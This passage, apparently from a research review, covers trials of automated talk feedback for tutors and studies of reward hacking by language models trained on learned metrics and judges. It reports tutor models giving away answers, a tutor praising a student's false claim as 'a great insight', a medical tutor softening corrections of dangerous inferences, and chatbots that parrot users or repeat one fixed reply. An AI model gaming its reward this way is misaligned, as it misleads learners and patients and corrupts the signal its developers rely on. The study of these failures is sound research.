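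The distinction matters when researchers use a classifier's probability as a measure of degree. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) trained RoBERTa-large on TalkMoves with restating and revoicing merged into a single "uptake" label, on which it reached an F1 of 0.67. They then used it to score 2,444 replies by human tutors and language models to students who had made mistakes. Replies with higher uptake scores also got higher ratings for pedagogical quality, even when the researchers compared only replies to the same student and controlled for length, politeness and other features.

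This seems to conflict with the 2021 results for one-to-one tutoring, where overlap had no detectable relationship with either outcome. But the ratings in this study added up four things: whether the tutor identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. A tutor who points out a mistake will often have to repeat it, so some of the relationship could come from the task itself. The uptake score had no significant relationship with the fourth item, telling the student what to do next. The reply with the highest uptake score, 0.99 out of 1, was "Actually, the correct product of 7 multiplied by 60 is 420, not 520." It repeats the student's wrong answer and gives away the right one before the student has had a chance to find it.

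## Does steering teachers and tutoring models by these scores improve teaching?

Lessons with higher uptake scores tend to get slightly better ratings, but the teachers in those lessons weren't trying to raise a score. When feedback or training raises the score, the teaching may or may not improve too. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials with people. They have also trained language models to tutor by rewarding them for judged teaching quality, which optimises the score far more strongly.

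### Trials with teachers and tutors

In these trials, software analyses recordings of lessons and sends a randomly chosen group of instructors a report on how they talk. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* summarises three earlier trials. One-to-one online mentors who received feedback took up students' ideas 10% more and talked 5% less. Instructors in a large online course took up students' ideas 13% more. School teachers asked 20% more focusing questions, which prompt students to explain their own thinking, but no other measured feature of their talk changed.

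The paper's own trial took place on Schoolhouse.world, a free platform where volunteers, most of them high school students, tutor small groups online. It covered two four-week SAT math courses in spring 2024, with 1,030 tutors, 7,443 learners and 6,508 recorded sessions. The researchers randomly assigned tutors to four conditions, and tutors who taught both courses were randomly assigned again for the second.

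| Condition | Assignments | Feedback to tutor | Feedback to learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 399 | None | None |
| Tutor only | 401 | Yes | None |
| Tutor and learners, goal message | 199 | Yes | Speaking up will help your own score |
| Tutor and learners, social message | 200 | Yes | Speaking up will help your peers too |

Tutors got up to six reports per course. Each gave the tutor's share of the talk, the proportion of learners who took part, and up to three moments from the tutor's transcript that illustrated a particular teaching move. The move changed during the course from eliciting learners' ideas, to revoicing and building on them, to prompting for reasoning. Every other report also included suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the transcript. In the last two conditions, learners saw how the previous session's talk was split between them and the tutor.

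The table below compares all three feedback conditions with the control group.

| Outcome | Control average | Change with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting, per hour | 17.16 | +1.41 (8%) |
| Uptake, per hour | 5.91 | +0.52 (9%) |
| Learner reasoning, per hour | 1.64 | +0.24 (15%) |
| Tutor's share of speaking time | 91.5% | No detectable change |
| Learners' session rating, three-point scale | 2.38 | +0.007 (not significant) |
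| Practice test score | 0.656 | −0.005 (not significant) |

The first three effects are statistically reliable but small, at about 0.12 standard deviations each. They amount to one extra instance of uptake for every two hours of tutoring and one extra instance of learner reasoning for every four hours. The two courses gave similar estimates, though neither estimate would have been convincing alone after correction for multiple comparisons. Technical failures may have weakened the effects, because feedback reached only 78% of the intended learner-sessions in the first course and 56% in the second. Adjusting for this raises the three estimated increases to between 10% and 17%. The reports to learners did not further change how anyone talked.

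The improvement in measured talk did not lead to better test results or ratings. The practice test estimate has a standard error of 0.005, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true gain of more than about 0.005. But four weeks is short, the tests differed from session to session, and the researchers had no scores from the SAT itself. One extra explanation from a learner every four hours might not change a test score even if it was valuable. An earlier pilot on the platform found higher practice test scores when both tutors and learners received feedback, although tutors in that pilot also talked more.

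### Why learner reasoning is better evidence than uptake

The trial measured uptake with the 2021 dependence classifier, which probably gives high scores to repetition. A tutor could have raised the uptake count just by repeating more of what learners said. The measure of learner reasoning is harder to raise this way because it depends on what learners say, and the researchers never showed it to tutors or learners. If tutors had only become more repetitive, learners probably would not have explained their thinking more often.

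The increase in reasoning is therefore good evidence that the feedback as a whole changed the sessions. It is weaker evidence that the feedback on uptake helped, because the reports also included advice to prompt for reasoning, and those prompts could have produced the whole increase. Separating the two effects would require a trial in which one group of tutors received feedback on uptake alone.

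A classifier also measured learner reasoning, and the researchers had validated only the eliciting and uptake classifiers on this platform's transcripts. Random assignment removes part of this problem. If the classifier misses the same share of reasoning in every condition, it still gets the direction of the difference right. An error would matter more if the feedback made it more common. For instance, learners who are asked "why?" may start more sentences with "because", and a classifier could count those sentences as reasoning even when they explain nothing.

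It's also unclear how much of the extra uptake was bare repetition, because the paper reports total uptake without separating repetition from questions and elaborations. Its summary of the earlier trials doesn't separate them either, and it's possible that no trial has. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifiers can't detect whether a move suited the moment.

Of the 17 tutors interviewed, one recalled advice to do better at "reinforcing what my learners are saying", which a tutor could follow by developing a learner's idea or by repeating it. Three had replaced "do you have any questions?" with "what questions do you have?", wording that the researchers had put in GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. The change takes little effort, but it may have a real effect if it makes learners more willing to ask. Learners in the feedback conditions asked 0.43 more questions per hour, though the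 increase was not statistically significant.

### Asking students whether the labels are right

Developers normally validate measures of student talk against labels from adult experts. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, also consulted the students. They used GPT-5.1 to label sentences from group work in an eighth-grade mathematics class, with codes such as "off-task", "claim" and "disagree". On transcripts that educators had labelled, the model's F1 scores ranged from 0.47 for disagreement to 0.95 for questions. The first author then showed four students labelled excerpts of their own conversations and asked whether they agreed with the model's labels.

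The students usually agreed with the model's labels. One student, Destiny, disputed 3 of 32. The few disagreements are still informative, because some were about the coding scheme itself. Ximena said "Math pisses me off" while working on a problem, and the model labelled this off-task. She argued that she was talking about mathematics, "but not in a good way". Diego suggested an answer of 28, which the model labelled as both a claim and a disagreement. He said he was only guessing, and asked why there was no code for a guess. More expert labels would not supply the missing code, because the experts use the same list.

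Ximena disputed another label. She had counted aloud, "Ten, twenty, thirty, forty", and the model labelled it a claim. She thought it should count as reasoning because she was trying to work out why a number was right. A classifier that looks for complete explanations could miss this kind of thinking aloud. Measures of talk can also miss students like a boy in the same class who rarely spoke but worked diligently on his own. Some Schoolhouse learners made a similar complaint about their participation figures. They had been typing in the chat, but chat messages were so short that they made up less than 1% of all words.

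Students' accounts are also an imperfect gold score. A student has a reason to deny being off-task, and may not remember weeks later what a remark was meant to do. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues spoke to only four students, all from one classroom, and did not ask whether the teacher's replies had built on what the students meant, which would check an uptake score more directly.

### Tutoring models trained on judged pedagogy

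Training a language model to tutor by reinforcement learning requires a reward for good teaching. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, combined a measure of the student's success with the verdicts of automated judges. Their tutor, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, helped a simulated student, played by a Llama model, with mathematics problems. At the end of each dialogue, the tutor received this reward:

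r = r_sol + λ · (r_ped − 1)

Here r_sol is the share of the student's sampled final answers that are correct after the dialogue. The judges check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its help was constructive. r_ped is 1 if every verdict is favourable; otherwise it is 0 and the tutor loses λ points.

Under this formula, a tutor can get a higher reward for giving away the answer than for guiding the student. If the tutor states the solution, the student then always answers correctly, and the judges reject the dialogue, the reward is 1 − λ. If the judges accept the dialogue and the student is then right with probability p, the reward is p. Guiding the student therefore gets a higher reward only when p is greater than 1 − λ. With no penalty (λ = 0), this is impossible. At λ = 0.75, guiding gets the higher reward if the student succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and above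 λ = 1 it always does.

The trained tutors behaved much as this calculation predicts:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate, percentage points | Dialogues that gave away the answer | Score from a separate pedagogical reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Without a penalty, the tutor produced the largest rise in correct answers, mostly by giving them to the student. Tutors with little or no penalty also reduced problems to fragments such as "2+3=?", even when their instructions told them not to. The training program calculates the solve rate by checking each answer against the known solution. But the simulated student answers with the whole dialogue in its input, so a correct answer may show only that the tutor stated it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note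 that a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned would measure learning better.

The penalised tutors also did better under two models not used in training, the separate reward model and a judge from a different model family, which measured the leaked answers in the table. On MathTutorBench, an independent benchmark, a reward model scored replies from a tutor trained with λ = 1.25 above human teachers' replies 57% of the time on guiding students step by step, up from 37% before training. But on tasks with known answers, the same tutor was no better at locating students' mistakes (0.35 against 0.39 before training) and still corrected only about 5% of them.

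In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to guide groups of medical students through diagnoses by asking questions. In early experiments with generic rewards for educational quality, the tutor learned two shortcuts. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor revealed it early, so students had less chance to examine the evidence themselves. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a student made a dangerous medical inference. They don't report how often each happened.

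They responded with a more detailed scoring guide and a large fixed penalty for unsafe advice, false medical claims or a malformed response. Retraining without that penalty lowered the tutor's safety score from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases. Its scores for teaching strategy (8.33 to 8.30) and managing the group (8.41 to 8.39) barely changed, so looking only at those would have missed the decline in safety. Three medical education experts rated the final tutor above OpenAI's o3, and so did 200 medical students on average, although the study measured the students' opinions of the tutor and not what they learned.

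In a smaller experiment, reported in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a tutor, with a larger Qwen model as judge. The judge read each conversation and awarded one point for each of five qualities, including stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The trained tutor began almost every turn with praise and a phrase such as "You mentioned that you're...", followed by the student's own words. When a simulated student wrongly said that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, the tutor called this "a great insight" and repeated it.

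Restating a student's words could plausibly make a tutor look as if it were adapting to the learner. But Tio and colleagues based their finding on an informal reading of transcripts, and did not remove the openers and rescore the conversations to see what they were worth. The phrase may have spread because the judge rewarded it, or because it happened to accompany something else the judge rewarded. (The next section looks at copying in dialogue models more closely.)

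They also used GPT-4.1 to count how often several tutors affirmed a student's factual error or failed to correct it. Their repetitive tutor had the lowest rate, at 0.27 errors per 1,000 words, so the results don't show that training on judged pedagogy made this problem worse. But the comparison is weak, because the untrained Qwen model's rate of 1.47 comes from a single error in 679 words, and because padding turns with praise and repetition lowers a per-word error rate.

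### The pressure on a teacher and on a trained policy

The Schoolhouse tutors were under little pressure to raise their uptake scores. No reward depended on the scores, and the tutors' reports gave figures for talk time and participation but only transcript examples for uptake. Of the 17 tutors interviewed, 13 had never acted on those examples. Most remembered trying to act on the figures by talking less and drawing learners in, but the tutors' share of the talk stayed the same. The difficulty they mentioned most was that learners didn't respond, and tutors need learners' cooperation to change the balance of talk, although they can ask better questions without it.

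A policy gets far more feedback than a human tutor, and all of it comes from the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues generated eight dialogues for each problem and scored them against one another, so one pass through their 10,000 training problems would produce 80,000 scored dialogues. After each comparison, training makes the features of the higher-scoring dialogues more likely, whether or not they helped the student. A human tutor who repeated every remark would probably notice that learners were puzzled and feel awkward. A simulated student may keep answering as before, and any objection it made would affect training only by changing the reward.

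The trials therefore tested only occasional advice to people who had their own reasons to teach well. If a school based pay or promotion on uptake scores, teachers would also have a reason to find out what the classifier counts as uptake, and the trials don't show what would happen then.

Feedback can also push tutors toward higher-scoring behavior when none of them is trying to raise a score. Researchers have already used the Schoolhouse data to explore having an algorithm choose which feedback each tutor receives. An algorithm that selected whichever advice raised measured uptake the most could end up telling tutors to repeat their learners more often, and they might do so in good faith.

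## Do dialogue models trained against a learned metric copy the user?

Tio and colleagues' tutor opened its turns by repeating the student, but nobody measured how the repetition affected the judge's score. Chatbot researchers have tested this more directly by using a learned metric as the reward for a dialogue model and examining what the model writes. (A later section covers such training as a general test of scorers.) Some of these models copy the conversation, while others settle on a stock reply or on long paraphrases of what the user wrote.

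### Blenderbot trained against six metrics

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test of six metrics that score a chatbot's reply from the conversation alone, without a reference answer. They also asked crowdworkers to rate 2,000 replies and calculated how well each metric's scores agreed with the ratings.

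| Metric | What a high score is meant to show | Spearman correlation with ratings, lowest and highest of three domains |
|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | The reply looks like the true next turn and not a random one | 0.52, 0.61 |
| USR masked-word | The conversation makes the reply's words predictable | 0.14, 0.45 |
| USR full | Both of the above, combined | 0.56, 0.59 |
| ATT | A person wrote the reply, not a machine | −0.10, 0.39 |
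| MAUDE | The reply fits the conversation better than a false one | 0.09, 0.36 |
| BlenderLM | The reply is probable under Blenderbot's language model | 0.20, 0.29 |

Deriu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020, against each metric in three domains: everyday conversations (DailyDialog), conversations about emotional experiences (Empathetic Dialogues) and small talk between people playing assigned characters (PersonaChat). For each of the 18 combinations of metric and domain, they ran the training ten times, with 7,500 updates per run, and kept the run that reached the highest reward. The published algorithm has no KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to its original way of talking.

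If the metrics had measured quality reliably, the replies should have improved. Instead, the policy typically converged on one of three degenerate strategies:

- The **parrot** copies parts of the conversation, sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you".
- The **fixed response** is the same reply to every conversation.
- The **pattern** is a fixed template with words from the conversation in the gaps.

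In one PersonaChat conversation, a speaker complained of living with 25 people and 3 toilets, and the other speaker suggested moving. The parrot's reply, which began "i've always wanted to move 25 people and 3 toilets", scored 8.5 on USR full, while human replies in that domain averaged 7.5. In a conversation about waiting for a manager's decision, a fixed response trained on MAUDE, "What kind of car did you get?", scored 0.99 out of 1.

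The fixed response won in 13 of the 18 combinations, the parrot in three and the pattern in two. All five strategies that used copied text came from training on USR retrieval or USR full, the two metrics that correlated best with human ratings. A developer who chose a metric for that correlation would therefore have picked one that led Blenderbot to copy.

### How copying scored against human replies

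The researchers also scored a plain copy of the conversation on every metric, including those where the policy had not learned to copy. The last column below shows the score for the strategy the policy learned, applied as a simple rule to every test conversation.

| Metric | Domain | Human | Untrained Blenderbot | Plain copy | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | DailyDialog | 0.928 | 0.440 | 0.998 | Parrot, 0.998 |
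| | Empathetic | 0.891 | 0.935 | 0.996 | Parrot, 0.994 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.925 | Fixed, 0.977 |
| USR masked-word | DailyDialog | 0.409 | 0.426 | 0.811 | Fixed, 0.505 |
| | Empathetic | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.885 | Fixed, 0.912 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.794 | Fixed, 0.852 |
| USR full | DailyDialog | 7.904 | 4.951 | 9.429 | Pattern, 7.091 |
| | Empathetic | 7.611 | 7.645 | 9.617 | Pattern, 7.240 |
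| | PersonaChat | 7.512 | 6.797 | 8.933 | Parrot, 7.542 |
| ATT | DailyDialog | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Fixed, 0.435 |
| | Empathetic | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.054 | Fixed, 0.731 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | Fixed, 0.813 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.664 | 0.921 | Fixed, 0.985 |
| | Empathetic | 0.942 | 0.820 | 0.935 | Fixed, 0.976 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.898 | Fixed, 0.933 |
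| BlenderLM | DailyDialog | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.233 | Fixed, 0.239 |
| | Empathetic | 0.264 | 0.087 | 0.358 | Fixed, 0.333 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.223 | Fixed, 0.250 |

A plain copy of the user's message outscored human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations of metric and domain. USR masked-word, USR full and BlenderLM scored the copy higher in all three domains. USR retrieval scored it higher in two and nearly tied them in the third, while MAUDE scored it higher only in DailyDialog. ATT never scored the copy higher, but it also scored human replies near zero in two domains and gave 0.813 to a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words.

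The human scores for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues may be unreliable. The paper's appendix lists identical scores for human replies and a retrieval bot on five of the six metrics, although crowdworkers rated the two slightly differently, so the researchers may have entered one set twice by mistake. The PersonaChat scores don't have this problem, and three of the six metrics still ranked copying above human replies on that dataset.

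Training did not always find the highest-scoring surface strategy. On USR full, plain copying scored higher than the trained policy in every domain (9.4 against 7.7 in DailyDialog, for instance). On USR masked-word in DailyDialog, copying would have scored 0.81, but the policy settled on a fixed response that scored about half a point. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the policy stops exploring too soon. In the run they plot, the share of identical replies rose from zero to 94% while the average reward rose only from 0.78 to 0.92. A policy that always writes the same sentence has little chance of discovering another strategy. So if a trained policy doesn't copy, that is weak evidence that copying would score poorly on the metric.

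### Why these objectives reward copying

USR retrieval, like the teacher uptake classifier, was trained to tell true replies from random ones. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) explain in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that a scorer trained this way can rely on matching content and learn little about whether the reply makes sense. In one example, an interviewer asks "What starting salary would you expect here?" and the reply offers extra salary for overtime. The reply is on topic but would suit the interviewer, not the candidate. Much of what a system produces when it parrots the user also belongs to the wrong speaker.

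The experiments support this explanation because they changed only the false replies. A ranking model trained with random false replies put the right reply first for 84.9% of conversations when the other candidates were random, but for only 68.4% when the candidates included wrong replies that resembled the conversation. Training on computer-generated false replies that shared content with the conversation raised accuracy to 75.8% on the test with similar wrong replies, but lowered it to 82.1% on the test with random ones.

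The 2021 study of the uptake classifier did not report scores for constructed copies. USR retrieval, which has a closely related objective, gave copies nearly perfect scores in two domains. This is indirect evidence about the uptake classifier, because USR retrieval scores replies against several turns of casual conversation, while the uptake classifier scores a teacher's reply to one remark.

The other metrics probably reward copying simply because repeated words are easier to predict. USR masked-word hides words in the reply and measures how well a language model can fill them in, which is easier when they have just appeared in the conversation. Language models also tend to give a high probability to text that repeats something earlier, which would explain the BlenderLM scores.

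### A language model as the judge

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, replaced the trained metric with an automated judge. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each prediction with what the person had written. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. Some versions of the trained model wrote out their reasoning before answering.

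| Training | Average log-probability of the real human replies | Comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making real replies more probable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without, but the policies became worse at predicting people. Two blinded human annotators never preferred a judge-trained policy's reply in 100 samples. The replies were long and full of needless affirmations and details. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the judge rewarded length, spelled-out reasoning and superficial coherence, whereas people's real replies are concise and depend on the context.

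### A counselling model that restates the patient

Readers can easily spot verbatim copying, but recent dialogue models have also learned to paraphrase the user. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They used the MindEval benchmark as the gold score. In MindEval, the trained model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

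Training on the reward model alone kept raising that model's score, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In one conversation, the counsellor asked whether the member had managed to pause before reacting when they noticed the irritation build, and the member answered "Kinda took over". The trained policy recapped the member's intention for the week, the things that had caused the irritation and the moment it took over, then suggested three exercises before asking a question.

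Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, along with each reply's reward-model score and a label showing whether it scored above or below the average for its conversation. The model is instructed to find flaws that the higher-scoring replies share and that make a reply worse for the reader. It describes each flaw precisely enough for another model to check a single reply for it. Dynalize discards any description that is based on only one conversation or overlaps with an existing penalty, and it adds at most one new penalty per round.

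A smaller Qwen model checks every training reply against the current list, and the policy trains on this reward:

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A reply that triggers one penalty can still beat a reply that triggers none, but only if the reward model favours it by more than half a point, which corresponds to a 62% chance of being preferred on the Bradley-Terry scale. The system removes a penalty when none of the sampled replies in a step triggers it. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps and the system removed their penalties, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list of penalties tended to grow. The system added 20 penalties over 200 steps.

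Two of the 20 penalties concern restating. The first, from step 30, covers replies that restate the member's words for three or more sentences before asking a question. The second, from step 117, covers elaborate paraphrase that repackages the member's last message in "denser, more clinical language". The policy may have moved towards denser restatements because the first penalty applied only to long ones, or GLM 5.2 may not have identified the denser ones earlier. The list of penalties doesn't show which explanation is right.

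Counsellors restate what people tell them, to show they are listening and to check that they have understood. The psychologists who supplied the preferences may well have favoured replies that did this, which would make restatement a partly valid cue, as it is in a classroom. Baldo and colleagues accept that a habit on the list can be harmless in a single reply. It becomes a problem when it appears in most replies, whatever the member has written.

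| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| MindEval's mark for natural, unformulaic replies, steps 150–200 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Listed habits per reply at the end | More than 4 | Fewer than 2 |

The last row is the weakest evidence because the penalised policy was trained on verdicts from the same model that counted the habits. MindEval is more independent, though GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and scored the conversations. The researchers therefore had two other language models score the same conversations. These models favoured the penalised policy by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The gains reflect all the penalties combined, so they don't show how much harm restatement did by itself.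 The study reports no ratings of the final conversations by psychologists or patients.

The policy still copied the user in longer conversations. In a second experiment, it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones included as context. This could have exposed repetitive phrasing, but the MindEval score again rose and then fell. The penalised version of this run had 13 penalties, including one for listing back details that the patient had already given.

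Restatement also returned after the researchers retrained the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one penalty. The reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), and training on the new model alone led to the same rise and fall in MindEval. Dynalize found mostly different habits with the new reward model, but one was opening a reply by restating the member's last message almost word for word. The extra comparisons covered all 20 habits, so those about restatement may have been too few to correct it.

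### Stories that repeat themselves

A policy can also become repetitive without copying anyone. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. Their baseline was the standard method, in which an automated judge scores each story against a rubric of criteria such as plot coherence and emotional resonance. The reward rose steadily during training, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories did not consistently improve.

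Their own method uses the same starting model as the judge, but has it compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. A new criterion joins every 100 steps and receives half the weight, so the target keeps moving. They measured n-gram repetition, which reflects how much a model reuses the same short runs of words:

| Model | N-gram repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Trained on rubric scores | 13.58 |
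| Trained with Motwani and colleagues' method | 7.52 |

Training on rubric scores raised repetition by 18%, and the new method lowered it by 35%. Some stories from the rubric-trained model also contained stray symbols or non-English text mid-sentence. The researchers attribute the repetition to judges that overlook redundant wording. That is plausible, but the scores have no margins of error, and nobody removed the repeated phrases and rescored the stories. The rubric-trained model wasn't worse overall. On one benchmark, a separate judge preferred its stories to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the new method. Human annotators compared only the new method with the untrained model, and preferred the new method 70.5% of the time.

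Baldo and colleagues trained a creative writing policy on a reward model alone. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

### Copying, self-repetition and rephrasing

These policies copy the user, repeat themselves or rephrase the user at length, and a check for one of these habits can miss the others. Deriu and colleagues measured the share of identical replies, and used BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words, to measure how much each reply overlapped with its conversation. The policy trained on USR retrieval in Empathetic Dialogues copied the user, with a BLEU overlap of 0.33 but practically no identical replies. The one trained on USR masked-word in DailyDialog gave the same reply every time and had an overlap of zero.

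Even combined, the checks identified the strategy in only 13 of the 18 combinations. Against ATT in PersonaChat, the policy kept producing the same few tokens in different orders and amounts, so its most common reply made up only 14% of all its replies. The researchers had to read the output to recognise it as a fixed response.

Word-overlap scores and counts of repeated phrases can both miss a model that rephrases what the user said. Suppose a member writes "I can't sleep before exams" and the model replies "It sounds as though anticipating an assessment disrupts your rest at night." The reply adds nothing, but the overlap formula from the teacher study gives it 0 because it shares no content words with the remark. A count of repeated phrases won't detect the habit either if the model writes a new sentence for each member's topic. Dynalize could detect it because a language model read the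 reply alongside the conversation.

The model that applies the penalties reads one reply at a time, so it can't detect an opening repeated across replies. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose the same way until GLM 5.2, which reads 32 replies together, wrote a penalty that explicitly covered the opening.

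A single reply can both repeat the speaker's earlier words and copy the listener's. In one DailyDialog conversation, a doctor asked a patient about recent exercise, and the parrot had to answer as the patient. Its reply consisted of the patient's own earlier complaint followed by the doctor's question, and USR retrieval scored it 0.9986.

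## Which surface strategies do reward models pay for?

In reward-model overoptimisation, a policy's score on a reward model keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. The counselling policy in the last section was one example. Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically in 2022, but their curves don't identify the habits behind it. Later researchers analysed trained policies' answers to find out which features accounted for the extra score.

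### How the gap grows

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score is then:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it trained on. A larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-n improves the gold score until d reaches 2.5, and the gain is gone by d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

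Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised gold scores. A larger policy gained less but did not overoptimise more, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The same problem occurs when developers skip the reward model and train a policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, most commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

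More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gold gain in a simplified model where answer quality is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large enough not to affect the limit, raising pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit by only 38%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support does not raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

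They checked this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log M fitted the best attainable gold score (R² = 0.992) only slightly better than log M did (0.990). A straight line in M fitted badly (0.571), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train any policies.

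### Rent and the capture index

Wang, Du and colleagues, whose Qwen and Llama reward models appeared in the first section, studied how policies gain the unsupported part of their scores. They built small policies and reward models from three families of open language models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. The starting policies answered 20,000 prompts, and the researchers used a gold score to pick the better answer in each pair. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger public reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. This produced 111,515 comparisons for training the small reward models.

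The team tried best-of-n on every combination of policy and reward model, with up to 256 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning takes more compute, so they limited it to the four combinations of Qwen and Llama, with three runs of 600 steps for each.

They measured the reward-model score and the gold score in standard deviations from the average for the starting policies' answers, which puts both on a common scale. They call the difference between them rent, borrowing the economists' term for income that someone gains without producing anything of matching value:

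rent = reward-model score − gold score

The capture index is the share of a policy's gain in reward that the gold score does not support:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in reward-model score)

If training raises the reward-model score by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.59, the capture index is 0.41. An index of 0 means the gold score rose as much as the reward-model score, an index of 1 means the gold score did not change, and an index above 1 means the gold score fell.

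After 600 steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. In the first run that paired a Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so almost all later gains in reward came without a matching gain in the gold score. Across the four combinations, the gold score ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

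This outcome is milder than the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to their KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. In single runs with other settings, the gold score fell by 0.067 under a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 under stronger ones. Training also improved the answers. Two judges from the unrelated Gemma family preferred answers from the Qwen policies trained on the Qwen reward model to those from the starting model 67% of the time.

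Some rent would appear even without a surface strategy, because any imperfect scorer overrates some answers by chance. The Qwen and Llama reward models' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold score. If both are normally distributed, answers that score one standard deviation higher on the reward model should score about 0.71 standard deviations higher on the gold score, which gives a capture index of 0.29. Best-of-n came close to that value, with indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Reinforcement learning ended well above 0.29, after moving the policies 112 to 261 nats from where they started.

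Reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit. Under best-of-n with 64 answers, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.17 with 80,000. The index was almost the same whether or not the policy and the reward model came from the same family, although reward models scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high from the start.

### What carried the excess

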